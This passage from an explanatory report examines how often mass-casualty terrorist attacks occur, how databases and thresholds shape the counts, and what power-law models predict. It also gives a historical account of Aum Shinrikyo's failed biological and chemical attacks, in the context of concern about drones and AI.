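# Mass-casualty terrorism with drones and AI: how often it happens, past attacks, and why it is rarer than feared

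## What counts as a mass-casualty attack

Terrorism is violence, or the threat of it, by non-state actors against people or property to influence a wider audience for a political, religious or social aim. Most attacks kill few people. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), a yearly ranking of countries by harm from terrorism, reports an average of fewer than two deaths per attack in 2025. A much smaller number kill or injure dozens of people, occasionally hundreds, and researchers call these mass-casualty attacks.

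Cheap drones and capable AI have led many officials and researchers to expect more mass-casualty attacks. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe a consensus that more advanced AI would raise the risk of catastrophic terrorism. Judging that expectation requires a base rate, which is how often such attacks have happened in a defined population over a defined period. The base rate depends heavily on what counts as a mass-casualty attack, and researchers disagree about that.

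### Where researchers draw the line

Researchers and analysts have not agreed on how many victims make an attack a mass-casualty attack. Chris Quillen, who published a history of mass-casualty bombers in 2002, set the threshold at 25 casualties because he wanted a figure high enough to reflect real devastation but low enough to leave a usable sample. In 2010, Gary Ackerman and Victor Asal preferred 100. The defence-intelligence company Janes classes an attack as "macro" if at least 10 people are killed or 50 are wounded or abducted, according to its *Help Centre*. It classes an attack as "extreme" if at least 100 people are killed or an iconic national building is seriously damaged, even if nobody dies.

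The December 2025 shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney, in which two gunmen killed 15 people, counts as a mass-casualty attack under some definitions but not others. The Institute for Economics & Peace calls it one, and it meets Janes' threshold of 10 deaths. It also meets Quillen's threshold of 25 casualties, dead and injured together, if at least ten people were injured. A threshold of 20 deaths would exclude it, and a threshold of 100 would exclude it even if the injured were counted.

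In defining a mass-casualty attack, whether to include the injured matters as much as how many victims to require. START's *Understanding and Combating Mass Casualty Terrorism (MCT)*, a project summary from a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, separates mass-casualty attacks from mass-fatality attacks. Bombs were the usual weapon in the mass-casualty group, while attackers more often used guns in the mass-fatality group. Readers of a claim about the weapons used in "most mass-casualty attacks" therefore need to know which group the author meant.

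In *A Preliminary Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates of Mass Casualty Terrorist Attacks*, Milton (2025) showed that changing the casualty threshold changes how common these attacks appear to be. He also found that some characteristics of countries and groups were associated with both mass-casualty and smaller attacks, while others were associated with only one kind. This is a reason for caution in applying lessons from ordinary terrorism, where most of the data lie, to mass-casualty attacks.

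### One person, a few people, an organisation

A lone actor is one person who plans and carries out an attack without direct help from a group. A small cell is a pair or handful of people who plan together without direction from an organisation. An armed group is an organised non-state force, such as an insurgency, a militia or a cartel.

Studies often blur the boundary between the lone actor and the small cell. Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, built a database of 120 European cases from 2000 to 2014 for a consortium led by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. Their "lone actors" include pairs and trios, as long as nobody outside directed or directly supported them. They required positive evidence on each point, so they excluded cases in which the number of attackers was uncertain. The dataset in HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism* is stricter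 and includes only people who acted alone, with evidence of a terrorist ideology. The Institute for Economics & Peace also distinguishes "lone-wolf" attackers from groups of two or more. The Bondi Beach gunmen would be lone actors for Ellis and colleagues if nobody outside directed or directly supported them, but a group for the Institute. Claims about how deadly or successful lone actors are therefore need adjusting before they can be applied from one of these datasets to another.

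Unlike individual attackers, armed groups usually have a constituency, the population whose support, recruits and money they depend on. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a group can lose this support by killing too freely. Restraint is a decision by an attacker or a group to kill fewer people than it could, on moral, religious, legal or strategic grounds. Outsiders find it hard to distinguish restraint from incapacity, because both result in a low death toll.

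### Two sizes of drone and two kinds of AI

A small drone is a commercial or home-built uncrewed aircraft, such as a consumer camera drone, that one person can carry and that lifts a few kilograms at most. A military drone is larger, carries heavier munitions and usually comes from a state. Armed groups may use either kind. Kempkey and colleagues describe Iranian designs reaching the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon, so "a militant drone strike" in a headline can refer to a small drone or a military one. Writers can easily miss this distinction when they infer from a strike by a state-supplied aircraft what a person with a hobby drone could do.

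Where an attacker goes matters too. Hard targets are guarded or fortified sites, and soft targets are places where unprotected people gather.

"AI" covers both chatbots, which a would-be attacker might use for information or planning, and software that steers or aims a drone or lets one operator direct several at once. Kempkey and colleagues report that by 2025 Ukrainian units had software with which a group of drones could coordinate a strike among themselves after an operator picked the target, but they knew of no operational use of swarms that chose and attacked targets without human input. A report of an "AI-enabled" attack may refer to either kind of AI, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

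For both, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better a person can do a harmful task with an AI tool than without it. If a man learns from a chatbot what he would have found in ten minutes with a search engine, the uplift may be close to zero even if the transcript is alarming.

### What the databases hold

Almost everything known about the frequency of terrorism comes from news reports, which researchers collect and code incident by incident. LaFree and Dugan (2007), in *Introducing the Global Terrorism Database*, explain why the usual methods of criminology do not work for terrorism. It is so rare that victim surveys find almost no victims, and active terrorists seldom give interviews. Governments often prosecute suspects for other offences, and politics may bias the figures they publish.

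| | Global Terrorism Database | TerrorismTracker | ACLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | START, University of Maryland | Dragonfly, a risk-intelligence company | An independent conflict monitor |
| Period | 1970 to 2020, without 1993 | Since January 2007 | From 1997 in Africa, worldwide only since the early 2020s |
| Unit | An attack that someone at least attempted | A terrorist incident in open sources | A political-violence or protest event, by place and day |
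| Injured people | Yes | Yes | No |

The Global Terrorism Database began as the index cards of Pinkerton, a private security firm that sold risk assessments to companies and preferred to include too much. It covered domestic attacks, while most rival collections covered only international ones. A database of only international attacks would omit the nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway and the Oklahoma City bombing, both in 1995, which LaFree and Dugan note had no known foreign involvement.

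START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) requires an incident to be intentional, to involve violence or an immediate threat of it, and to be carried out by non-state actors. The incident must also meet at least two of three conditions: it has a political, economic, religious or social goal; it is intended to coerce or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims; and it falls outside legitimate warfare. Profit alone does not count as a goal, but a cartel massacre can still qualify under the other two conditions, since it may be meant to intimidate a whole town and its victims may be civilians.

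Two of START's counting rules affect mass-casualty figures in particular. START treats explosions in different parts of a city as separate incidents even when they are nearly simultaneous. If four truck bombs in different parts of a city killed 15 people each, the database would show no attack with 20 or more deaths, even though 60 people had died. START also includes attackers in the death toll, according to Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database*, which can push a suicide attack over a threshold that its victims' deaths alone would not meet.

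START requires at least one high-quality source for each event and concedes that this makes its figures conservative where such sources are scarce. Our World in Data adds that remote, unsuccessful and less deadly attacks are the most likely to be missing. The recorded share of mass-casualty attacks is therefore probably somewhat too high, at least where the press works normally, though massacres in remote war zones can also go unrecorded. Collection methods changed in 1998, 2008 and 2012, which caused some of the jumps in the totals at those dates. The series has since ended because the project lost its funding, according to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

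For later years, most writers use TerrorismTracker, which supplies the data for the Global Terrorism Index. TerrorismTracker contains over 66,000 incidents, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index* page. These figures can't safely be joined to START's older series, because START warns that its data aren't directly comparable with other datasets, which use different definitions and sources.

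The Index's headline score is also a poor guide to mass-casualty attacks, and the counts of attacks and deaths behind it are more useful. Vision of Humanity's *GTI Methodology* gives a country one point for each incident, three for each death, and half a point for each injury or hostage. Leaving injuries aside, a hundred attacks that kill one person each therefore add 400 points to a country's raw score for the year, while a single attack that kills a hundred people adds 301.

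ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) records battles, shelling, air and drone strikes, violence against civilians and protests, along with the parties involved and the reported deaths. It does not label events as terrorism, so users must decide which ones qualify. It is the best of the three for drone strikes in wars, but nearly useless for counting terrorist attacks worldwide unless someone sorts the events first. It has no figures for the injured, so nobody can apply a threshold of 25 people killed or injured to it.

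### Plots that leave no trace

The Global Terrorism Database leaves out nearly all foiled plots, which are planned attacks that someone stopped before the attacker carried them out. START requires that attackers be "out the door", on their way to the target. Planning, reconnaissance and buying supplies are not enough. The database therefore includes a planted bomb that fails to explode, but not a bomb seized from a flat a week before it was due to be planted.

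Other researchers do collect plots, but they miss many. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that some never become public, especially when the plotter gave up or the authorities stepped in early. Police may have reasons to keep quiet, and a plotter who soon loses interest leaves nothing for journalists to find. Uneven press coverage also skews the sample of plots that do become public. In parts of Europe, the team found far more coverage of religiously inspired plots than of right-wing ones.

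These gaps distort any figure for the share of plots that police foil. The Institute for Economics & Peace puts it at 68 per cent for plots involving only adults between 2022 and 2025, but that figure covers only plots that came to light. Including arrests that were never made public would raise the share. Abandoned plots were neither foiled nor carried out, and they may be the largest group.

### Attacks inside wars

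Wartime attacks are numerous but hard to classify, because insurgents attack both soldiers and civilians, sometimes in the same hour. START acknowledges that terrorism and insurgency overlap and that its database does not include every insurgent attack. An incident needs to meet only two of the three further conditions, so an attack on troops can be included if it has a political goal and is meant to send a message to a wider public. START's coders flag doubtful cases so that users can filter them out, and they record the most likely alternative, such as guerrilla action or ordinary crime. They have applied the flag systematically only to attacks after 1997.

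Only one per cent of terrorism deaths in 2025 occurred outside conflict-affected countries, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. Leaving out insurgent attacks on soldiers can therefore change a global count more than any trend in the data. This matters especially for drones, since armed groups have used them mostly on battlefields. A strike on a barracks on a day when soldiers' families are visiting may count as an act of war, a terrorist attack or both, depending on the definition used.

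### Expected harm

The reasons why mass-casualty attacks are rare are easier to compare with the risk broken into parts. Kempkey and colleagues use a standard decomposition:

**expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity**

The attempt rate is how often people try an attack, the success rate is the chance that an attempt works, and severity is the harm a successful attack causes. If attempts are counted per year and severity is measured in deaths, multiplying the three gives expected deaths per year. Halving any one of them therefore halves the total, and a large rise in one matters little if another stays near zero.

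It helps to distinguish attempt rate from severity because one can rise without the other. *Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk assessment from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites a study of nearly 400 groups active between 1968 and 2008. Groups attacked more often as they grew in size and experience, but their individual attacks did not become deadlier.

The formula is limited because analysts often have only a best guess for the probabilities, a problem the Combating Terrorism Center review notes in the simpler version, risk = probability × severity. The terms also affect one another. For example, guards at one site may lower the chance of success there and send the attacker to a less protected target. Kempkey and colleagues do not try to measure the size of the effects they discuss and judge only whether each term is likely to rise. Counting foiled plots as attempts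 raises the attempt rate and lowers the success rate without changing the expected harm, so a success rate means little unless its author defines an attempt.

Each past attack or plot is evidence about one or more of the three terms (attempts, success rate and severity). Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the Tokyo subway attack, had money and the will to kill, so its failures are evidence about success and severity. Al-Qaeda's disputes over killing civilians bear on attempts, because a group may choose not to attack, and the small number of willing attackers also keeps attempts low. Attacks with trucks, rifles and drones of different sizes are evidence about severity, while police reduce the success rate when they stop a plot. Kempkey and colleagues think chatbots' help with planning could raise attempts and successes sooner than severity, because an attacker still has to obtain materials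 and act in the physical world without being caught.

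## How often mass-casualty attacks happen and who commits them

The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 2,944 terrorist attacks in 2025, which killed 5,582 people. Only one of them killed more than 100. In that attack, on 9 October, fighters killed about 120 soldiers at an army position in northern Burkina Faso. Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), a coalition of al-Qaeda affiliates in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, claimed responsibility.

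One year of data is too little for a reliable figure. In 2024, five of roughly 3,800 attacks killed more than 100 people, about four times the 2025 share. The deadliest attack of 2024 killed 237 people, and the deadliest of 2023, Hamas's assault on Israel, killed more than 1,100. The share also depends on how the threshold is worded. The Institute lists two more attacks in Burkina Faso in 2025 at 100 deaths each, and describes both as killing "at least 100". Counting attacks with "100 or more" deaths therefore gives three in 2025, or 0.1 per cent.

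The average attack in 2025 killed 1.8 people, down from 2.1 the year before, but the twenty deadliest attacks on the Institute's list killed 1,284 in total. Those twenty made up 0.7 per cent of the attacks and caused 23 per cent of the deaths.

All twenty took place in sub-Saharan Africa, and the Institute attributes every one to an armed group: nine to JNIM, nine to Islamic State and its affiliates, and one each to al-Shabaab in Somalia and Boko Haram in Nigeria. Some of these attributions come only from local media, because nobody claimed the attack. In eight of the twenty, the attackers targeted army camps, posts or patrol boats. In two more, at Djibo in Burkina Faso and Mahaas in Somalia, they assaulted soldiers and seized a camp or town. The toll of 63 for Mahaas is al-Shabaab's own claim. In the other ten, the dead were mostly villagers, worshippers and mourners. Only one of the twenty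 descriptions mentions a drone, which JNIM used to watch a barracks before its fighters stormed it.

Pakistan does not appear among the twenty, although it ranks first in the Index, with 1,139 deaths in 1,045 attacks. It averaged 1.1 deaths per attack, compared with 14.3 in Burkina Faso, where the total fell by 45 per cent in 2025 while deaths per attack rose. The number of attacks in a country is therefore a poor guide to where the largest ones will happen.

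In 2025, terrorists killed 57 people in 53 attacks in the West, close to the average of about 52 deaths a year since 2007. The Institute reports a rise of 280 per cent because the year before was unusually quiet, with about 15 deaths. Two attacks caused 29 of the 57 deaths. A man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people, and the Bondi Beach gunmen killed 15 and injured 42. The West has recorded 990 deaths from terrorism since 2007, and the worst year was 2016, with 194.

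The one per cent of terrorism deaths that occurred outside conflict-affected countries, in the West and elsewhere, amounts to about 60 people. *Politically Motivated Killers*, a study of terrorist murders on US soil from 1975 to 2025 by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, concludes that the public often greatly overestimates the danger.

### A count four times as high

The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a Pentagon-funded research institute, links 23,968 deaths in Africa in 2025 to militant Islamist groups. That is more than four times the Institute for Economics & Peace's figure for terrorism deaths worldwide. The Africa Center reports a 24 per cent rise from 2024, while the Institute reports a 28 per cent fall worldwide.

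| Deaths in 2025 | Africa Center | Institute for Economics & Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia | 8,813 | 300 to 360 |
| Burkina Faso | about 4,900 | 846 |
| Nigeria | about 4,200 (Lake Chad Basin only) | 750 |
| Mali | about 2,850 | 300 to 360 |

Several of these figures are approximate because they come from published percentages, but rounding cannot explain gaps this large. The gaps arise mostly because the organisations count different things. According to a note to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Africa's Active Militant Islamist Groups* (2026), the data cover violent events involving the listed groups and do not try to separate the perpetrators. The totals therefore include militants killed by soldiers and people killed when JNIM fights Islamic State's branch in the Sahel. The Institute counts only deaths that terrorists cause.

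The effect is clearest in Somalia. The Africa Center attributes 6,051 of the 8,813 deaths there to battles and 2,676 to remote violence, a category that includes air and drone strikes. Fewer than 100 deaths fall outside those two categories. Forces from the Puntland region, with American and Emirati air support, spent the year attacking Islamic State's Somali branch, and that campaign accounts for 1,675 deaths. Most of that campaign would not count as terrorism under any definition. In North Africa, 17 of the 19 deaths were in Algeria, where security forces hunted down militants.

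The Institute counts soldiers as well as civilians, so that distinction doesn't fully explain the difference. Its figures include a JNIM attack on a barracks but not an army attack on a JNIM camp. Civilians make up a minority of the Africa Center's total, and their share is highest in northern Mozambique, at about half.

Nobody knows how much of the gap would remain if battles and air strikes were excluded. The Africa Center combines ACLED's data with data from several other monitors, and sources give different death tolls even for single events. For example, JNIM claimed to have killed 200 soldiers at Djibo in May 2025, while the Institute lists 100 deaths. The Africa Center also thinks its Sahel figures are probably too low, because governments there restrict reporting.

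People who repeat the number often leave out the counting rule. The Washington Times (2026), for example, reported "23,968 terrorism-related fatalities" across Africa. The Africa Center's total is useful for measuring how much violence surrounds these groups, but it is the wrong source for how often mass-casualty attacks happen. It adds up deaths without showing how many people died in each event, and many of the largest events may be battles.

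### Fifty years of attacks

The best count over a longer period comes from *50 Years of Mass-Fatality Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Hertelendy et al., 2021). For the paper, a group of emergency physicians searched the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2019, left out ambiguous cases, and sorted the remaining 168,003 attacks by number of deaths. About half, 85,225, killed nobody. Another 67,356 killed between one and ten people. The death toll is unknown for 9,077.

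| Threshold | Attacks, 1970–2019 | Share of all attacks | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 dead | 6,345 | 3.8% | 26 |
| More than 50 dead | 554 | 0.33% | 300 |
| More than 100 dead | 149 | 0.09% | 1,130 |

About three attacks a year worldwide meet the highest threshold. Their share is close to the 2025 figure for attacks with 100 or more dead and nearly three times the figure for more than 100 dead. About this much agreement is to be expected from such small numbers in two different databases.

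Tin and colleagues' bands show that the apparent frequency of mass-casualty attacks depends strongly on the threshold, a point Milton made from the same database. Raising the threshold from ten deaths to 100 removes 98% of qualifying attacks. Counting injuries instead of deaths raises the number. Tin and colleagues found 360 attacks that injured more than 100 people and 149 that killed more than 100. The proportion of attacks that qualify also depends on the denominator. Among attacks that killed at least one person, about one in 500 killed more than 100.

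Mass-casualty attacks make up one in 26 terrorist attacks or one in 1,130 in the same records, depending on the definition. Both figures are correct, but the first includes shootings with eleven dead, while the second mostly covers massacres, large bombings and mass hostage-takings.

START researchers built a dataset of mass-casualty attacks from the Global Terrorism Database and found that these attacks account for a far larger share of casualties than of incidents. They found little evidence of a new era of mass-casualty terrorism. The attacks had become more frequent shortly before the study, but casualty rates from them were no higher than in several earlier periods since about 1970. Most of the attacks took place in developing countries.

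### Organisations and lone actors

START found no simple profile of the perpetrators, who ranged from left-wing guerrillas in Latin America to religious cults and ethnic nationalist movements in Africa. Organisations were more likely to carry out mass-casualty attacks if they had ties to several partner groups, had long experience of violence, controlled territory, were based in a non-democratic country or had a religious element in their ideology. JNIM and Islamic State's African branches have most of these features, though START's project predates the present wars in the Sahel.

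According to START, many of the attacks that killed more than 100 people had only one attacker at the scene, often backed by a much larger organisation. A man who drives a truck bomb into a market on an armed group's orders is not a lone actor, because others chose the target, built the bomb and paid for it. This distinction is easy to miss in claims that "one person" can now kill hundreds.

Estimates of the share of attacks committed by true lone actors vary widely. The sociologist Ramón Spaaij estimated in *Understanding Lone Wolf Terrorism* that they committed 1.8 per cent of attacks in 15 countries, mostly in Europe and North America. The Institute for Economics & Peace estimates that they committed 93 per cent of fatal attacks in the West over the past five years.

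Both figures can be right. Spaaij's covers fatal and non-fatal attacks, and includes decades when organisations such as the IRA and ETA were bombing and shooting regularly. The Institute's covers only fatal attacks in a recent period when organised groups have become much less active in the West. Investigators or researchers could tie 44 per cent of Western attacks to a particular group in 2007, but fewer than 20 per cent in 2025. This doesn't prove that the rest were lone actors, because a pair or a small cell may also have no affiliation, but it is consistent with lone actors committing a larger share of attacks.

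The 93 per cent figure still needs some care. Vision of Humanity's *Terrorism spreads as lone wolf attacks dominate the West*, the press release for the previous year's Index, gave the same figure for the five years to 2024. The two periods share four years, so the figure may not have changed, or the Institute may have carried it over. It is also based on few attacks. Excluding New Orleans and Bondi Beach, terrorism killed 28 people in the West in 2025, so there were at most 30 fatal attacks that year. The figure is also a share of attacks, not deaths, and a quarter of the West's deaths in 2025 came from Bondi Beach, which the Institute counts as a group attack.

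Whether lone actors kill more people per attack than groups depends on the country. The political scientist Brian Phillips combined Spaaij's cases with group attacks from the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2010 (described in Good Authority, 2016). Across the 15 countries, the average group attack killed almost one person and the average lone attack about half as many. Group attacks were still deadlier in most of the countries after he accounted for other explanations, but in the United States lone attackers were usually deadlier.

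Phillips's main explanation is that organised groups find it hard to operate in the United States. The authorities monitor calls and internet traffic on a large scale, and the FBI can follow an organisation across state lines, while Europe has no equivalent federal police. A person who tells nobody about his plan leaves much less for them to find. Phillips is unsure why American lone attackers also kill more people than lone attackers elsewhere, but suggests that shooters may imitate one another or have easier access to powerful guns.

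His explanation is more about how often attacks are attempted and succeed than about how deadly they are. If surveillance stops most group plots, the groups that still get through may be the smaller and less ambitious ones. That would lower the average death toll of group attacks, but it would not show that groups lack the capacity to kill on a large scale. An organisation carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Phillips treats as a rare exception to his result for the United States.

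Comparing average death tolls is also a poor way to study mass-casualty attacks. When a typical attack kills one person or none, a difference of half a death between averages is compatible with almost any pattern among attacks that kill fifty or more. The twentieth deadliest attack on the 2025 list killed 43 people, while the deadliest attack by a single individual in the West killed 14.

### Heavy tails

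Statisticians describe attack sizes as heavy-tailed, which means that attacks many times larger than the average are rare but to be expected. Human heights, by contrast, stay close to the average. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) illustrate the difference in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*. If American heights followed a heavy-tailed pattern called a power law, with the same average as now, nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

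They fitted this pattern to a database of terrorist attacks since 1968, compiled largely by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The database contained 9,101 attacks with at least one death. These killed 4.35 people on average, and the deadliest, the destruction of the World Trade Center, killed 2,749. (The database lists the 11 September attacks in New York, Washington and Shanksville as separate events.) On a bell curve with the same average and spread, 2,749 would lie 87 standard deviations above the mean, so nobody should ever see an attack that deadly. Under a power law, a long enough record will eventually contain one.

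In a power law, the frequency of an event of size x is proportional to x^−α, where the exponent α sets how quickly large events thin out. The pattern need not hold for small attacks, so researchers fit it only above some minimum, m. Adding up all sizes from x upwards gives the share of those attacks that kill at least x people:

**P(X ≥ x) = (x / m)^−(α − 1)**

Clauset and colleagues estimated an exponent of 2.38 for attacks with 12 or more deaths. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated 2.4 for attacks with ten or more deaths, using a later version of the database with 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007.

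With m = 10 and α = 2.4, the exponent in the formula is −1.4, so the share of these attacks that kill at least 100 people is (100/10)^−1.4 = 0.04, or one in 25. Each doubling of the death toll makes an attack about 2.6 times rarer, whether from 10 to 20 or from 500 to 1,000. This constant ratio distinguishes a power law from a bell curve, on which each further step up is rarer by an ever larger factor.

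Tin and colleagues counted 6,345 attacks with more than ten deaths, of which 149, or 2.3 per cent, killed more than 100. Clauset and Woodard's power law predicts 4 per cent, which is the right order of magnitude but nearly twice the observed share. The two studies used different databases, years and exclusions, so the mismatch does not refute the power law, but it is a reason to treat the formula's estimates as approximate.

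### The chance of another 11 September

By the same formula, about one in 2,600 attacks that kill ten or more people would kill at least 2,749, because that toll is 275 times the minimum of ten and 275^−1.4 is about 0.0004. About 8.3 per cent of deadly attacks in the decade to 2007 killed ten or more, so about three in 100,000 deadly attacks would be this large.

Clauset and Woodard's fuller calculation, which uses whole numbers of deaths and allows for error in the exponent, gives a probability of 0.000027, or one in 37,000, that a single attack kills at least 2,749 people. The probability that none of 13,274 attacks reaches that toll is (1 − 0.000027)^13,274, or about 0.70, so the chance of at least one is about 30 per cent.

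They first removed the World Trade Center attack from the data so that it would not influence the estimate of its own probability. The largest attack left was the August 2007 truck bombing at Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people. They then drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, refitted the curve to each sample, calculated the chance of a 2,749-death attack, and averaged the results. They repeated the analysis with a minimum death toll estimated from the data, and with two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, both of which eventually fall faster than a power law.

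| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance per deadly attack | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, minimum fixed at 10 deaths | 0.000027 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, minimum estimated | 0.000035 | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 0.000016 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 0.000009 | 11% | 6–17% |

Their main result is a probability of 11 to 35 per cent. They conclude that the size of the 2001 attack was not a statistical fluke, given forty years of smaller attacks. All four fits support at least that conclusion, since even the lowest estimate is far above the 1 per cent threshold they use for an unlikely event.

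The precise chance is much less certain. Clauset and colleagues had rejected the log-normal in 2007, but the 2013 analysis, which looked only at the tail, could not distinguish it from the power law, and the two give estimates that differ by a factor of three. The real uncertainty is wider still. When Clauset and Woodard fitted each type of weapon separately and combined the results, the chance rose to 56 per cent. When they fitted only international attacks, which made up 12 per cent of the database, they got 48 per cent. A subset of attacks cannot be more likely to contain such an event than the whole set, so at least one of the fits must be substantially wrong.

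They also forecast the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths between 2012 and 2021, under three assumptions about how many deadly attacks the world would see each year. The chance was 4 to 12 per cent with about 400 attacks a year, 19 to 46 per cent with 2,000, and 64 to 94 per cent with 10,000. No attack in those ten years killed that many people. At 2,000 attacks a year, that was the more likely outcome under every curve, but one decade is too little evidence to tell a true chance of 20 per cent from one of 45 per cent.

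The forecast depends so heavily on the number of attacks because the fitted curve assumes the same distribution of attack sizes however many attacks occur. In the expected-harm formula, this means severity follows a set pattern and only the attempt and success rates change. If that is right, halving the number of deadly attacks also roughly halves the chance of a catastrophic one, as long as that chance is small. Governments can then reduce the danger of another attack on the scale of September 11, 2001 by suppressing ordinary terrorism.

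### What the fit cannot predict

That conclusion holds only if the distribution of attack sizes stays the same when the number of attacks changes, and the evidence for this is mixed. Clauset (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, notes that the power law still holds, with different exponents, when researchers separate attacks by weapon or by the target country's level of development, but not when they separate them by region or tactic. The worldwide curve may therefore combine several different patterns. A single global curve would miss changes like Burkina Faso's fewer but deadlier attacks in 2025.

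The curve also does not predict where or when an attack will happen. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that their method does not show which groups attack, and they doubt that anyone could make accurate estimates for a single country or type of weapon. A 30 per cent chance over forty years therefore does not help police decide whom to watch.

Critics objected most to Clauset and Woodard's assumption that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging process. Paddock (2013) noted in *Editorial*, the journal's introduction to the debate, that the discussants had questioned both this assumption and the modelling of rare events. Terrorists copy one another, groups attack in campaigns, and governments react, so one attack changes the odds of the next. Clauset and Woodard call it foolish to believe the assumption in any strong sense, but argue that it works as an approximation for attacks worldwide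 over decades. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects more broadly to predicting rare events from past history alone.

Clauset and colleagues argued in 2007 that severe attacks need no special explanation, because large and small attacks fall on the same power-law curve. Milton's finding that some characteristics of countries and groups are associated with only one of the two counts against this. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because many different processes can produce a power law, so a shared curve cannot show that large and small attacks have the same causes. For example, al-Qaeda's leaders spent years on the 2001 attacks, while preparing a knife attack may take an afternoon.

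The fit is least reliable when attackers' tools or the defences against them change. It is based only on attacks that happened between 1968 and 2007, so it reflects the policing and weapons of those years. Clauset and Woodard list technology among the factors that are likely to change over time and affect how deadly attacks are. Their data end before armed groups had many small drones and long before anyone could consult a chatbot, so the curve cannot show whether either will make large attacks more common. Any estimate of their effect has to come from what attackers have tried and how it went.

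## Aum Shinrikyo: a rich group that killed far fewer than it intended

Attacks that kill many people may be rare because they are technically hard. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is a good test of that explanation because it had advantages few violent groups have. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, millions of dollars to spend on weapons, and leaders with scientific and medical training. It tried for five years to kill on a large scale with biological and chemical weapons. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killed 14 people, while two gunmen shot dead 15 at Bondi Beach in 2025.

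### From yoga school to mass murder

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara, founded Aum in Tokyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga school. By 1985 he was predicting an apocalypse. He first taught that his followers could avert it, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it (Bleek, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Membership grew from about 4,000 in 1989 to 10,000 in 1995. By then the sect controlled about two dozen properties in Japan and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia.

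The first victims were people close to the sect. In late 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret to keep the authorities away. When the dead man's best friend tried to leave a few months later, members killed him. Later in 1989 they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, together with his wife and one-year-old son. Bleek thinks these crimes made later ones easier for the inner circle, and made it harder for its members to leave because each now had something to hide.

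In 1990 Aum ran candidates for parliament, spending millions of dollars and winning very few votes. The humiliation seems to have changed Asahara's aim from surviving the apocalypse to starting it. He ordered his followers to acquire a biological weapon. They also pursued ideas from science fiction, including plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, and several of them visited the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla to read about earthquake machines. The sect bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium there, and bought rifles and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union.

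| Date | What Aum attempted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Botulinum toxin, near two US naval bases, Narita airport, parliament, the Imperial Palace and a rival sect's headquarters | 0 |
| 1993 | Anthrax, in Tokyo | 0 |
| 1993 | Botulinum toxin again, against individuals and a subway station | 0 |
| June 1994 | Sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto | 8 |
| March 1995 | Sarin, on the Tokyo subway | 14 |

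The authorities did not notice the 1990 attempts. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from an Aum building, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

At Matsumoto, members were trying to kill judges who were hearing a case against the sect. They killed seven people at the time and injured more than 500, and an eighth victim died in 2008. Nine months after Matsumoto, ten members took part in the attack on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush hour. That attack made Aum famous, but it was a hurried attempt to disrupt a police investigation of the sect, so it is a poor measure of what Asahara had hoped to do.

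The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives the older official figure of 12 deaths in the Tokyo attack, while most recent counts give 14. Figures for the injured vary much more. Tucker's *Toxic Terror* reports more than a thousand, while the Council, citing the US State Department, says about 6,000 people sought medical attention. Many of those 6,000 were probably frightened rather than poisoned.

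The police response ended the weapons programmes within weeks. Officers arrested Asahara on 16 May 1995. During the investigation, an assassin killed Hideo Murai, a senior member who had sometimes relayed Asahara's orders. Testimony from other members was still enough to establish Asahara's role, according to *A Pivotal Year*, a journalist's account of the case. Japan executed Asahara and twelve followers in July 2018. Mori, in *The Aum Shinrikyō Executions and a Society in Denial*, describes interviews with six of the twelve, who come across as ordinary and rather polite men.

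The sect survived under a new name and renounced violence. In 2026 police found tens of millions of yen in cash at the home of Asahara's wife and second son, according to TokyoReporter's *Police seize tens of millions of yen in raid on home* (2026).

### What held the group back

Most of what outsiders know about the inside of the weapons programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people, and had apparently never questioned members in detail about the biological ones. The witnesses, however, were recalling events from up to two decades earlier, and Murai was dead and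 could not be interviewed. Bleek's account supports the study, but he worked on its early stages, so the two are not independent.

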